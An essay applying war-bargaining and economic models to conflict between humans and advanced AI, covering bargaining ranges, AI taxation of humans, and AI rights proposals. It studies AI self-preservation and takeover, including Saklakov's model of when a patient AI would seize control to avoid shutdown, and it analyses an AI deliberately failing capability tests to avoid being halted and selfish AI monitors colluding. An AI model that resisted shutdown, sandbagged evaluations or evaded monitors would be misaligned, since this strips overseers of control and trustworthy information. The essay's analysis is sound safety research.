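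Suppose side A would win a war against side B with probability p, and the war's damage to A and B would equal fractions a and b of the prize. Both sides would then rather accept any division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b than fight. Fearon calls this the bargaining range.

Now suppose the prize is worth 100, the AI has a 0.99 chance of winning, and its losses from fighting would be 0.5. War is then worth 99 − 0.5 = 98.5 to the AI. This is its disagreement point, so it will concede at most 1.5, of which 1 comes from the humans' small chance of winning and 0.5 from the losses it avoids by not fighting. If the humans' losses from fighting would be 20, their disagreement point is 1 − 20 = −19, so they would rather surrender everything than fight.

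| AI's chance of winning | Cost of the war to the AI | Most it will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 70 |
| 90% | 5 | 15 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

These are upper limits, and humans might get much less. In Fearon's simplest version of the game, one side makes a demand and the other either accepts it or fights. If the AI made the demand, it would demand everything, because humans would still prefer accepting that to war. To get close to 1.5, humans would have to convince the AI that they would fight rather than accept less.

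Humans can also increase the most the AI would concede. This maximum rises by 1 for each percentage point added to their chance of winning, and by 1 for each extra unit of damage they could do. Suppose they had a plan to wreck data centres that would do the AI another 10 units of damage but wouldn't change who won. The maximum would rise from 1.5 to 11.5. Defences that can't win a war may therefore still be worth having, if the AI can't disable them first.

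Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling. An AI that disliked it would concede more. If its satisfaction rose with the square root of its share, for example, it would concede up to about 3 percent of the prize instead of 1.5 percent. But an AI that valued only complete control would concede nothing, because 98.5 percent of the prize would be worth no more to it than none.

He also assumes that the sides can divide the prize. He thinks they usually can, by paying each other or drawing lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* illustrates this with two countries that draw lots for a holy site. The loser has no reason to accept the result once it is known.

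### How bargains fail

In an information failure, the two sides disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value fighting at $80, and no division of the money could satisfy both. Fearon points out that ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the two sides could compare what they know. They don't do this because each has reasons to bluff or keep secrets.

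In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. So Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

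An AI and humanity could be in the same position. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning a war at 99 percent, while humans think the odds are even and expect the war to do them harm worth 20. Humans will demand at least 50 − 20 = 30, and the AI will offer at most 1.5. A deal is possible only if humans put their own chance of winning below 21.5 percent. The AI could try to prove its strength, for example by breaking into a military network, but people would then repair the flaw it had used.

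A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose humans would win a war against an AI this year with probability 0.7 but would almost certainly lose one next year. The disputed resources yield 100 a year, and both sides value each year at 90 percent of the one before, so the whole future is worth 1,000. Attacking now is worth 700 to the humans, minus the cost of the war. If they wait, the AI can give them at most 100 this year, and from next year it can take everything. The humans should therefore attack unless the war would cost them more than 600.

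As in the race between states, the rising side can't guarantee that a division will last. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

### Why an AI and humanity might fight

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and concludes that both kinds of failure are unusually likely. He argues that nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory. There have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and a weapon devastating to one side, such as a virus, may do nothing to the other. Humans may also be overconfident. People who think of AI systems as obedient tools might put their chance of winning at 100 percent and see no point in negotiating.

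Goldstein expects the AI's power to keep growing as developers add computing power and data. Some of this growth might be sudden, especially if AI systems improve themselves. Sudden growth is more dangerous than steady growth, because two sides can gradually adjust their terms if the balance of power changes slowly.

Some of the most important issues to negotiate would change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would humans who agreed to let the AI improve itself. Compromise doesn't solve this problem, because even a partial concession on either issue shifts some power.

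Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at obvious lines, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to stop there. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests creating clear lines on purpose, for instance by giving AI systems a territory like Antarctica. He also revives Leó Szilárd's 1955 idea that governments publish "price lists" for war. In his version, the lists might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers. His other proposals include measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth.

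Goldstein limits this argument to AI of roughly human power. He writes that such models have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side's losses from a conflict shrink towards zero as the gap in power widens. Fearon's model still gives a result in that case, but it is the last row of the table, where humans get at most 0.02. Goldstein's argument is mainly about the years before a superintelligence exists, when humans could still win a conflict or do serious damage. Humans would also have the strongest reason to act first in those years, and might only need to switch off some computers to do so.

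Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Clifton thinks advanced AI systems may be able to check each other's promises, but this wouldn't prevent every war. If each side commits to a demand before learning what the other has committed to, the demands may be incompatible, as when both drivers in a game of Chicken lock their steering wheels.

### Whether humans could live on the settlement

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize expects a misaligned AI to negotiate. He sees no good reason to think that any of the usual causes of war would apply between humans and AI. Assuming AI transforms the economy this century, he puts the chance that a misaligned system directly causes human extinction at about 5 percent. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* similarly argues that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade for rational parties who can communicate, whatever their values.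 Simple economic models treat each person as entirely misaligned with everyone else, yet they don't generally predict war.

Goldstein's reasons for expecting bargains to fail are a direct answer to this. Another critic, replying to Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that an AI would negotiate but expects the terms to be poor for humans. The critic argues that an AI has no selfish reason to give humans more than the resources it would need to get rid of them, which could be very little. Barnett has suggested that people might still be well off with a share as small as 0.01 percent. The critic replies that housing everyone at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take more than 5 percent of the world's land.

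That figure is slightly too high. At Bangladesh's density, about 8.2 billion people would need 6.3 million square kilometres, which is 4.2 percent of all land, or 4.7 percent without Antarctica. The figure exceeds 5 percent only as a share of habitable land. The objection still clearly holds, because 0.01 percent of all land is about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Northern Ireland, and would hold 19 million people. Even the 1.5 percent from the worked example would hold only 2.9 billion. Bangladesh also has exceptionally fertile soil and imports much of its fuel.

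Barnett's share looks better if the AI expands into space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so 0.01 percent of the Sun's output would be about 220,000 times the energy that reaches the whole planet. The critic answers that an AI that wanted to expand would need Earth's resources most at the beginning, when it was building power plants and launching equipment and any delay would reduce what it could eventually reach. People would still need food during those years, and an AI's promise to make them rich later would be another promise they couldn't enforce.

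Humans might demand more by threatening to destroy what the AI wanted. The critic doubts that even setting off every nuclear weapon would do enough damage to make the AI provide for 8 billion people. On this view, a settlement may well be more likely than extermination but still much worse than the present, so its likelihood is a poor reason to build AI faster.

### Trade and theft

Fearon's model is about dividing what already exists, but humans might also offer to produce things. People who doubt that an AI would be interested often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that humans would trade with ants if they could talk to them. Ants could clean pipes or leave people's kitchens in return for sugar, and she estimates that a colony of a million could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean for about $5 a day. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so the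 communication problem that prevents trade with ants wouldn't apply.

The economic argument for trade is comparative advantage, which *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, which would have taken the person 20,000 joules to make. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that it would have needed 20 joules to make. Both sides gain, even though the AI uses less energy to make either product.

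In the essay's example, the AI could instead seize the 10,000 joules that the person spends on one video and use them to make 500 videos. It would gain 10,000 joules by stealing, compared with the 10 joules per video it saves by trading.

The essay claims that if the person could make 100 videos and the world would end that day, the AI would rebel even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That figure seems to leave out the trade the AI would lose. Trading for 100 videos saves it 1,000 joules, enough to make 50 more videos, while seizing the energy would let it make 50,000 more. If it would lose only the day's trade by failing, it would need a one in a thousand chance of success for rebellion to be worthwhile. That is still an alarmingly low threshold, and only the risk of punishment or some other loss would raise it further, not comparative advantage.

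### An AI that lives off human work

The economist Henry Thompson argues that theft has drawbacks for the thief, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants human-owned zinc to make paperclips. He removes the humans' protections one at a time and asks whether the AI would still hold back from stealing the zinc.

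| What humans can still do | What restrains the AI | What humans get |
|---|---|---|
| Punish it | Fear of sanctions | The market price |
| Move to a rival AI's territory | Loss of future income | What is left after a moderate levy |
| Nothing | Its interest in their future output | What is left after a tax, if it is patient |
| Produce only what they need to live | A lack of anything worth stealing | Payment in advance, or being left alone in poverty |

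At first, governments can fine the AI or cut off its electricity, so it is better off buying zinc than stealing it. The threat is credible only if punishing the AI harms humans less than the theft did. Humans would therefore put up with small thefts, much as societies tolerate some crime.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, humans move some of their production to a rival that takes less. He calls this a "market for theft". This protects people only if they can move and the AIs don't agree to divide the population.

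If one AI controls everything, humans have no choices left. For this case, Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down and rules a territory has reason to rob its people moderately, because he will live off their future work. Olson called this an "encompassing interest". The AI can either take S in the first year and only s a year afterward, because its discouraged victims produce so little, or tax them and get T every year.

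Let δ be the value the AI puts on next year's income relative to this year's. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, which means that

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI's discount factor δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67, for taxing to be worth at least as much as stealing. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. If it is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. He thinks it might even commit itself to a fixed tax, so that people would invest more and it could collect more.

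In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because several AIs have uncertain claims to the same people. He borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's study of producers in west central Africa who dealt with stronger bandits before colonial rule. Humans produce only enough to live on, so an AI that wants zinc has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. It will do so if its discount factor for the wait is at least I/E, where E is what trade is worth to it and I is what it gets by ignoring humans. If E is 50 and I is 40, the factor must be at least 0.8.

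Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but by his own payoffs, humans who are paid in advance do better than humans whom the monopolist taxes, because the first group can refuse to work. A superintelligence might be able to force them to work. Thompson discusses slavery and argues that a patient owner would feed, heal and educate its slaves for as long as that raised their output. This may be right, but a strike is much harder to sustain against an owner that controls the food supply.

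He concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if the AI doesn't care about the future and humans can neither punish it nor escape to a rival.

### When patience favours takeover

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about patience. In its model, an AI receives one unit of reward in each period it runs. Humans shut it down with probability p in each period, unless it first gives up C units of reward to remove their control for good. If the AI's discount factor is γ, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C.

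If γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per period, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C. The AI therefore rebels if the cost of takeover, C, is less than 48.75 periods' worth of reward. An impatient AI with a γ of 0.5 wouldn't rebel even if takeover were free and the risk of shutdown were 50 percent per period, because it puts so little value on the future rewards that takeover would protect.

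The two results are compatible because Thompson's monopolist is already in control. Nobody can shut it down, so it only has to decide how to treat the people it rules. Saklakov's AI still faces a threat, and it can remove that threat without losing anything humans produce. A patient AI might do both, first taking control and then taxing people moderately. Humans would survive, but the AI alone would set the terms on which they lived.

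Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and the AI were shut down when it failed, an attempt would be worth 49.5 − C, and even the patient AI would do better to cooperate. So people could prevent a rebellion without being sure of defeating it.

The model also leaves out negotiation. If humans could guarantee never to use the off switch, cooperating would be worth 100 to the patient AI, and it would have no reason to rebel. But humans would be giving up a major safeguard, and the AI might not believe them. Fearon's commitment problem, in which neither side can credibly promise restraint, underlies Saklakov's argument that humans who know an AI would gain from a takeover will try to shut it down first, so there can be no stable peace between them.

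### The need for human output

Thompson's monopolist spares people because it wants what they make. In his formula, s is small because the AI's income collapses when its victims stop working. An AI that could run the zinc mines itself would lose less by robbing them. With the other numbers unchanged, the patience required rises from 0.67 to 0.75 when s goes from 10 to 20, and to 0.86 when s is 30. Once s equals the tax, at 40, the AI gains by stealing however patient it is. Horses lost their protection in roughly this way when engines replaced them, and Mohseni's bargaining model deals with the same danger for humans.

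In a footnote, Thompson argues that comparative advantage would keep an AI wanting human output, because its processing power would be better spent on designing nanomachines than on routine production. But the objection about the 500 cat videos applies here too, as does Yudkowsky's point that an AI might prefer to use Earth's sunlight itself.

*AGI & War* raises a similar doubt about an argument by the economist Garett Jones, who finds it reassuring that powerful countries today trade with weak ones instead of destroying them. Most of the value in today's economy comes from people, so a conqueror who killed them would destroy most of what it could gain. That would no longer be true if machines did the work.

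Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect of its projects. He suggests that people could bribe it to be more careful, but it is hard to see what they could offer if it wanted nothing they had.

Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point. She adds that AI could become very powerful before then, so people might remain useful in some niches for a while. In Thompson's model, this would protect them only if they brought the AI more than it could get by using the land and energy they use itself.

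## Bargaining once humans are no longer needed

An AI that gained nothing from people would leave them in the position of the creatures Hume imagines in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). These creatures live among humans and can reason, but are too weak ever to make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that humans ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but that justice wouldn't restrain humans, because it exists for the benefit of parties who can help or hurt one another. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them.

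Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine American Indians were in it too, and had stopped treating them with even basic humanity. He added that men, when united, were strong enough to deny women all property, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance. So a weaker party that can reason may have a chance if the strong are divided.

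The Greek historian Thucydides describes a people who could reason as well as their opponents but were still destroyed. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The Melians argued that Athens might one day need to appeal to fairness too, and that attacking them would make enemies of all other neutral states. The Athenians replied that sparing Melos would make them look weak to their subjects. They offered to let the Melians keep their land in return for tribute. The Melians refused, hoping for help from Sparta that never came. After a siege they surrendered, and the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children as slaves and sent 500 colonists to settle the island.

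Thucydides probably composed most of the speeches in the Melian Dialogue himself, but the outcome is clear enough. The Melians' arguments were quite good but gave them no leverage. Athens still offered them terms because it wanted their tribute, whereas an AI that had no use for tribute would have no reason to offer any.

### What a selfish AI would pay for help

Some economists and AI executives hope that humans and AI will have a relationship that benefits both, which biologists call mutualism, because each will need the other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models how the terms of that relationship would change as an AI came to need people less.

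Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if no deal were reached (its disagreement point), which can be much worse than what it had before the two sides met. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection prefers paying to having the shop burned down, but would be better off if the gang had never come.

In the model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive. Humans then need only a quarter of the resources to live as well as before, because 4 × 1/4 = 1.

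If humans get enough to keep up the labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on, it produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, or output per unit of resources. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of that amount, where θ is its independence. An AI with a θ of 0 can produce nothing without people, and an AI with a θ of 1 doesn't need them.

An AI that cares nothing for humans could take everything and produce κθ, where κ is its capability and θ is the fraction of output it can produce without them. If it leaves humans a share x that keeps them working, it produces κ(1 − x), so it gains from their help only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans need a share of 0.25 to be as well off as before, so exchange can keep them that well off only while θ is below 0.75, assuming that share is also enough to keep them working. This condition doesn't depend on κ, so a very capable AI that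 needed people for half its output would be willing to leave them as large a share as a weak AI that needed them equally.

Humans also have leverage if they can do damage. Let γ be the output the AI would lose to that damage if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and human help. The most the AI would concede is then 1 − θ + γ.

| Independence θ | Most the AI would pay for help alone | Human welfare at that share, compared with before AI | Damage γ that humans must exceed to do better than before AI |
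|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 137% | None |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 |

Against a fully independent AI, humans would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) briefly suggests a "dead hand" system that, if the AI took over, would destroy resources it valued. But such a system would have to be able to destroy more as the AI's potential output grew. A system that could destroy 30 units of output gives a γ of 0.3 against an AI able to produce 100 units, but only 0.03 against one able to produce 1,000.

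As in Fearon's model, these are upper limits. An AI with all the bargaining power would give humans only enough to keep them working, or enough to match their disagreement point if that was higher. If humans would lose half their welfare in a breakdown, they could end up with half of what they had before AI, even while the AI could produce nothing without them. In Mohseni's hypothetical example, where an AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, humans become worse off than before AI when θ is about 0.34, although a good enough deal remains possible until θ reaches 0.67.

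### How much the AI would have to care

If θ is 1 and γ is 0, humans have no leverage and depend on the AI's alignment, α, which is the weight it puts on human welfare. It puts the remaining weight, 1 − α, on its own output. If κ is 10, leaving humans a quarter of the resources reduces the AI's output by 2.5 units and gives humans 0.63 units of welfare. The AI prefers this to taking everything only if 0.63α is greater than 2.5(1 − α), so α must be above 0.80. If κ is 100, the loss is 25 units and α must be above 0.975.

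An AI with all the bargaining power has to care even more about humans, because it stops giving as soon as it values keeping the next bit more than the benefit humans would get from it. In the last column of the next table, human productivity rises in step with capability, from 4 to 40 to 400.

| Capability κ | Minimum α | Minimum α if the AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum α if human productivity keeps pace |
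|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

The trend matters more than the exact numbers, which mean little because α depends on the units of output and welfare. Mohseni concludes that the required alignment approaches perfection as capability grows, but only under the premise of "insatiable goals", meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to humans. This premise fails if the AI has a goal it can finish, or if human needs shrink as fast as the AI's abilities grow, as in the last column.

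Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. About 42 percent of the combinations required an α of at least 0.9 when the AI's goals were insatiable, but none did otherwise. Exchange alone was enough in about 37 percent of the combinations, whether or not the goals were insatiable. These percentages depend on the ranges of the parameters and aren't probabilities.

The thresholds for θ, γ and α are theorems, so anyone who accepts the model's set-up has to accept them. But the model assumes that AI will become independent of humans, that its bargaining power will grow, and that humans will be able to do it relatively less damage. Mohseni names two developments that would make AI independent, AI able to do all human work and robots able to run the whole supply chain for computing, but allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing. These assumptions are plausible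 in the long run, but even Yudkowsky and Soares expect a new superintelligence to depend on human industry for a while.

### Promises, hidden ability and rival suppliers

In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, humans make a deal with an AI that still needs them, then decide whether to let it become more capable and independent. They halt it if they expect the next deal to be worse for them. Halting it may hurt both sides, because a more capable AI could produce enough to make everyone better off. If the AI could commit in advance to a later division of the output, humans would halt it only when no division would leave both sides better off.

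A partly aligned AI can make the problem worse. In one worked example, humans sometimes halt even though halting leaves both sides worse off. This happens in 65 percent of the possible later situations if the AI doesn't care about humans, and in 86 percent if it partly cares about them (α = 0.8). The AI that cares more gives humans a better first deal, so they have more to lose by going on. They never halt once α reaches 0.998.

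Humans would also need to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI would have a reason to do badly on its tests, including a well-meaning one that wanted to continue its work. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, and evaluators catch 60 percent of attempts to hide ability. Hiding is then worth 4 on average, and the AI does it if hiding sets it back by less than 4. Because a well-meaning AI has the same reason to hide, getting caught would not be evidence that an AI was misaligned. The result requires highly capable AIs to be fairly rare, since otherwise humans wouldn't trust a low score. Humans in the model halt an AI they catch hiding, but they also halt one that is honest about its ability. A heavier penalty might deter hiding if the AI had something else to lose.

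Even while an AI needs human help, it may not need any particular group of humans. If several countries can sell it electricity, they will undercut one another until none is better off than it would be without a deal. To keep their leverage, suppliers have to act together or control something nobody else can sell, such as the most advanced chips.

Whoever controls such a chokepoint could do well while everyone else does badly. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group needs no goodwill from the AI until θ passes 0.92, but the rest of the population needs an α of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. The difference comes from the seemingly realistic assumption that ordinary people have less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict.

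Competition among AIs would help humans less than competition among humans would hurt them. AIs bidding against each other for human help would offer up to its full value, 1 − θ, but that value still falls to zero as the AIs become independent of humans.

Competition could also eliminate the AIs that care about people. An AI that leaves humans a quarter of its resources has less to grow with than a selfish AI that keeps everything. If AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep, selfish AIs will spread unless expected penalties take more than a quarter of their resources. If the penalty is half of what they own, monitors have to catch more than half of the selfish AIs. But the monitors might be AIs from the same population. Suppose they would catch 90 percent of selfish AIs if all the monitors were loyal, and that selfish monitors catch none. Selfish AIs would then take over once they made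 up more than 44 percent of the population.

### Horses and mitochondria

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years. But Mohseni argues that this partnership has lasted because the cells still need them. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Domestic animals are also numerous, but their owners control how they live.

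The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses horses to argue that comparative advantage wouldn't guarantee human survival.

An essay in reply, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, objects that the theory doesn't apply to horses. The economist David Ricardo, who developed it, assumed that either country could refuse to trade and look after itself. Horses never agreed to trade with their owners and couldn't leave. Their alternative to work was death, so the theory's guarantee that trade leaves nobody worse off than they would be alone didn't protect them. This objection supports Yudkowsky's conclusion and draws the same distinction as Mohseni does between a party's disagreement point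 and how it would fare without the other side. The essay adds that conquerors sometimes take both people's land and their labour.

Humans do have one advantage over horses, which is that they decide how quickly to build their replacements.

### Cheap to keep, or left alone

Yudkowsky argues that a very rich AI would not look after people just because doing so would take a tiny share of its wealth. He points out that Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, won't give a stranger $77, which is about the same fraction of his wealth as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Mohseni agrees that growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to be generous.

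Growth would help a great deal, however, if the AI cared even slightly. If humans could live as well as before on 0.01 percent of all resources, the share Barnett has suggested, the minimum α for an AI with a κ of 100 would fall from 0.975 to about 0.016. But that share of the Earth's land would be far too small, as the estimate based on Bangladesh showed.

An independent AI might also leave humans alone. Mohseni accepts that if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they could go on living as before without a deal. But an AI could also make people much poorer without attacking them or breaking any law, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

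Yudkowsky doubts that developers would settle for an AI with modest wants. He writes that if OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect AIs that work hard, but an AI can work hard at a task that has an end. His argument is therefore a reason to think insatiable goals are more likely, but not proof that every powerful AI would have them.

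### Property and contracts for AI

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They argue that under present law an AI has little to lose by fighting, because its developer owns it and has both the ability and a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it whenever it pursues the wrong goals.

In this model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and leaves the victim with nothing. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. A round of trade is worth only 3 to each side, but they can keep trading, and after 1,667 rounds each has gained more than it could have by attacking. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless because the victim would not survive to sue, but neither side would want to end a long series of small, profitable deals.

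More rounds of trade would not stop an impatient AI from attacking, although Salib and Goldstein write that parties who valued the future less than the present would generally just need more rounds. If the AI values each round at 99.9 percent of the one before, trading forever for a payoff of 3 per round is worth 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than it would get by attacking. Even a patient AI might attack if it expected humans to attack first.

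Rights would also make punishment possible. An AI that expects its developer to shut it down anyway has no reason to fear a fine, but an AI with savings does. Fines could therefore provide the heavier penalty that is missing from Mohseni's result on hidden ability. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because AIs could use these rights to quickly become stronger or to hide how strong they were.

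They limit the proposal to AIs of moderate power. They concede that the most powerful systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk from attacking them. If such systems came first, they expect humans would die whether or not AIs had rights.

They also admit that trade depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of electricity, it will want the energy that keeps people alive. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't consume chips. But an AI with enough energy could presumably make more chips, so a chip shortage might become an electricity shortage.

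Rights could also help a moderate AI become powerful enough to stop needing anyone. Salib and Goldstein think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, conflict is practically certain without rights. Their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If people could keep control in some other way, or could decline to build the AI, giving it money might make people less safe.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further by proposing that AIs have an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they need. It argues that even a superintelligence would keep such a contract, partly because AIs would want protection from one another. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, AIs could respect each other's property without respecting humans' property. And humans who permanently gave up control of the computers would also lose much of their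 ability to halt or penalize the AI.

### What humans could settle in advance

Suppose people used their present leverage to get an AI to promise them a quarter of all resources forever. The AI would have good reason to agree if people could otherwise halt it. Once it was independent, it would have no selfish reason to keep the promise, and human courts couldn't enforce it. Mohseni argues that enforcement would then have to come from another AI, which would itself need to care about humans, or from a constraint inside the first AI, which is a form of alignment.

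| Commitment | What makes it possible early | What could enforce it after independence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of resources for humans | The threat to halt development | A stronger AI that cares about humans, or the AI's own values |
| Contracts and property rights for both sides | The AI's need for human work and resources | The same, since trade no longer gives the AI a reason to comply |
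| A system to destroy computers after a takeover | Human access to data centres | The threat itself, if the AI can't disable or outgrow it |
| A limit on the AI's independence | Human control of factories and power stations | Nothing, but independence doesn't arrive while the limit holds |

Dividing enforcement among several AIs might help, as division among men helped the women in Hume's example, but only if at least one strong AI had a lasting reason to side with people.

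An advantage of limiting AI systems' independence from humans is that people would enforce the limit while they still had leverage. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on humans for labour, chips and power, as well as what the systems can do. An AI can deliberately fail a test of its abilities, but it would have more trouble hiding that a chip factory no longer employed anyone. People could also refuse to let AI systems run the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, without human workers.

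Such a limit would be expensive. A company that replaced its last workers with robots could undercut one that kept them, and a country that allowed this could outproduce one that didn't. Rival governments would therefore have to agree on the limit, and check that the others kept to it, before the machines could manage without people.
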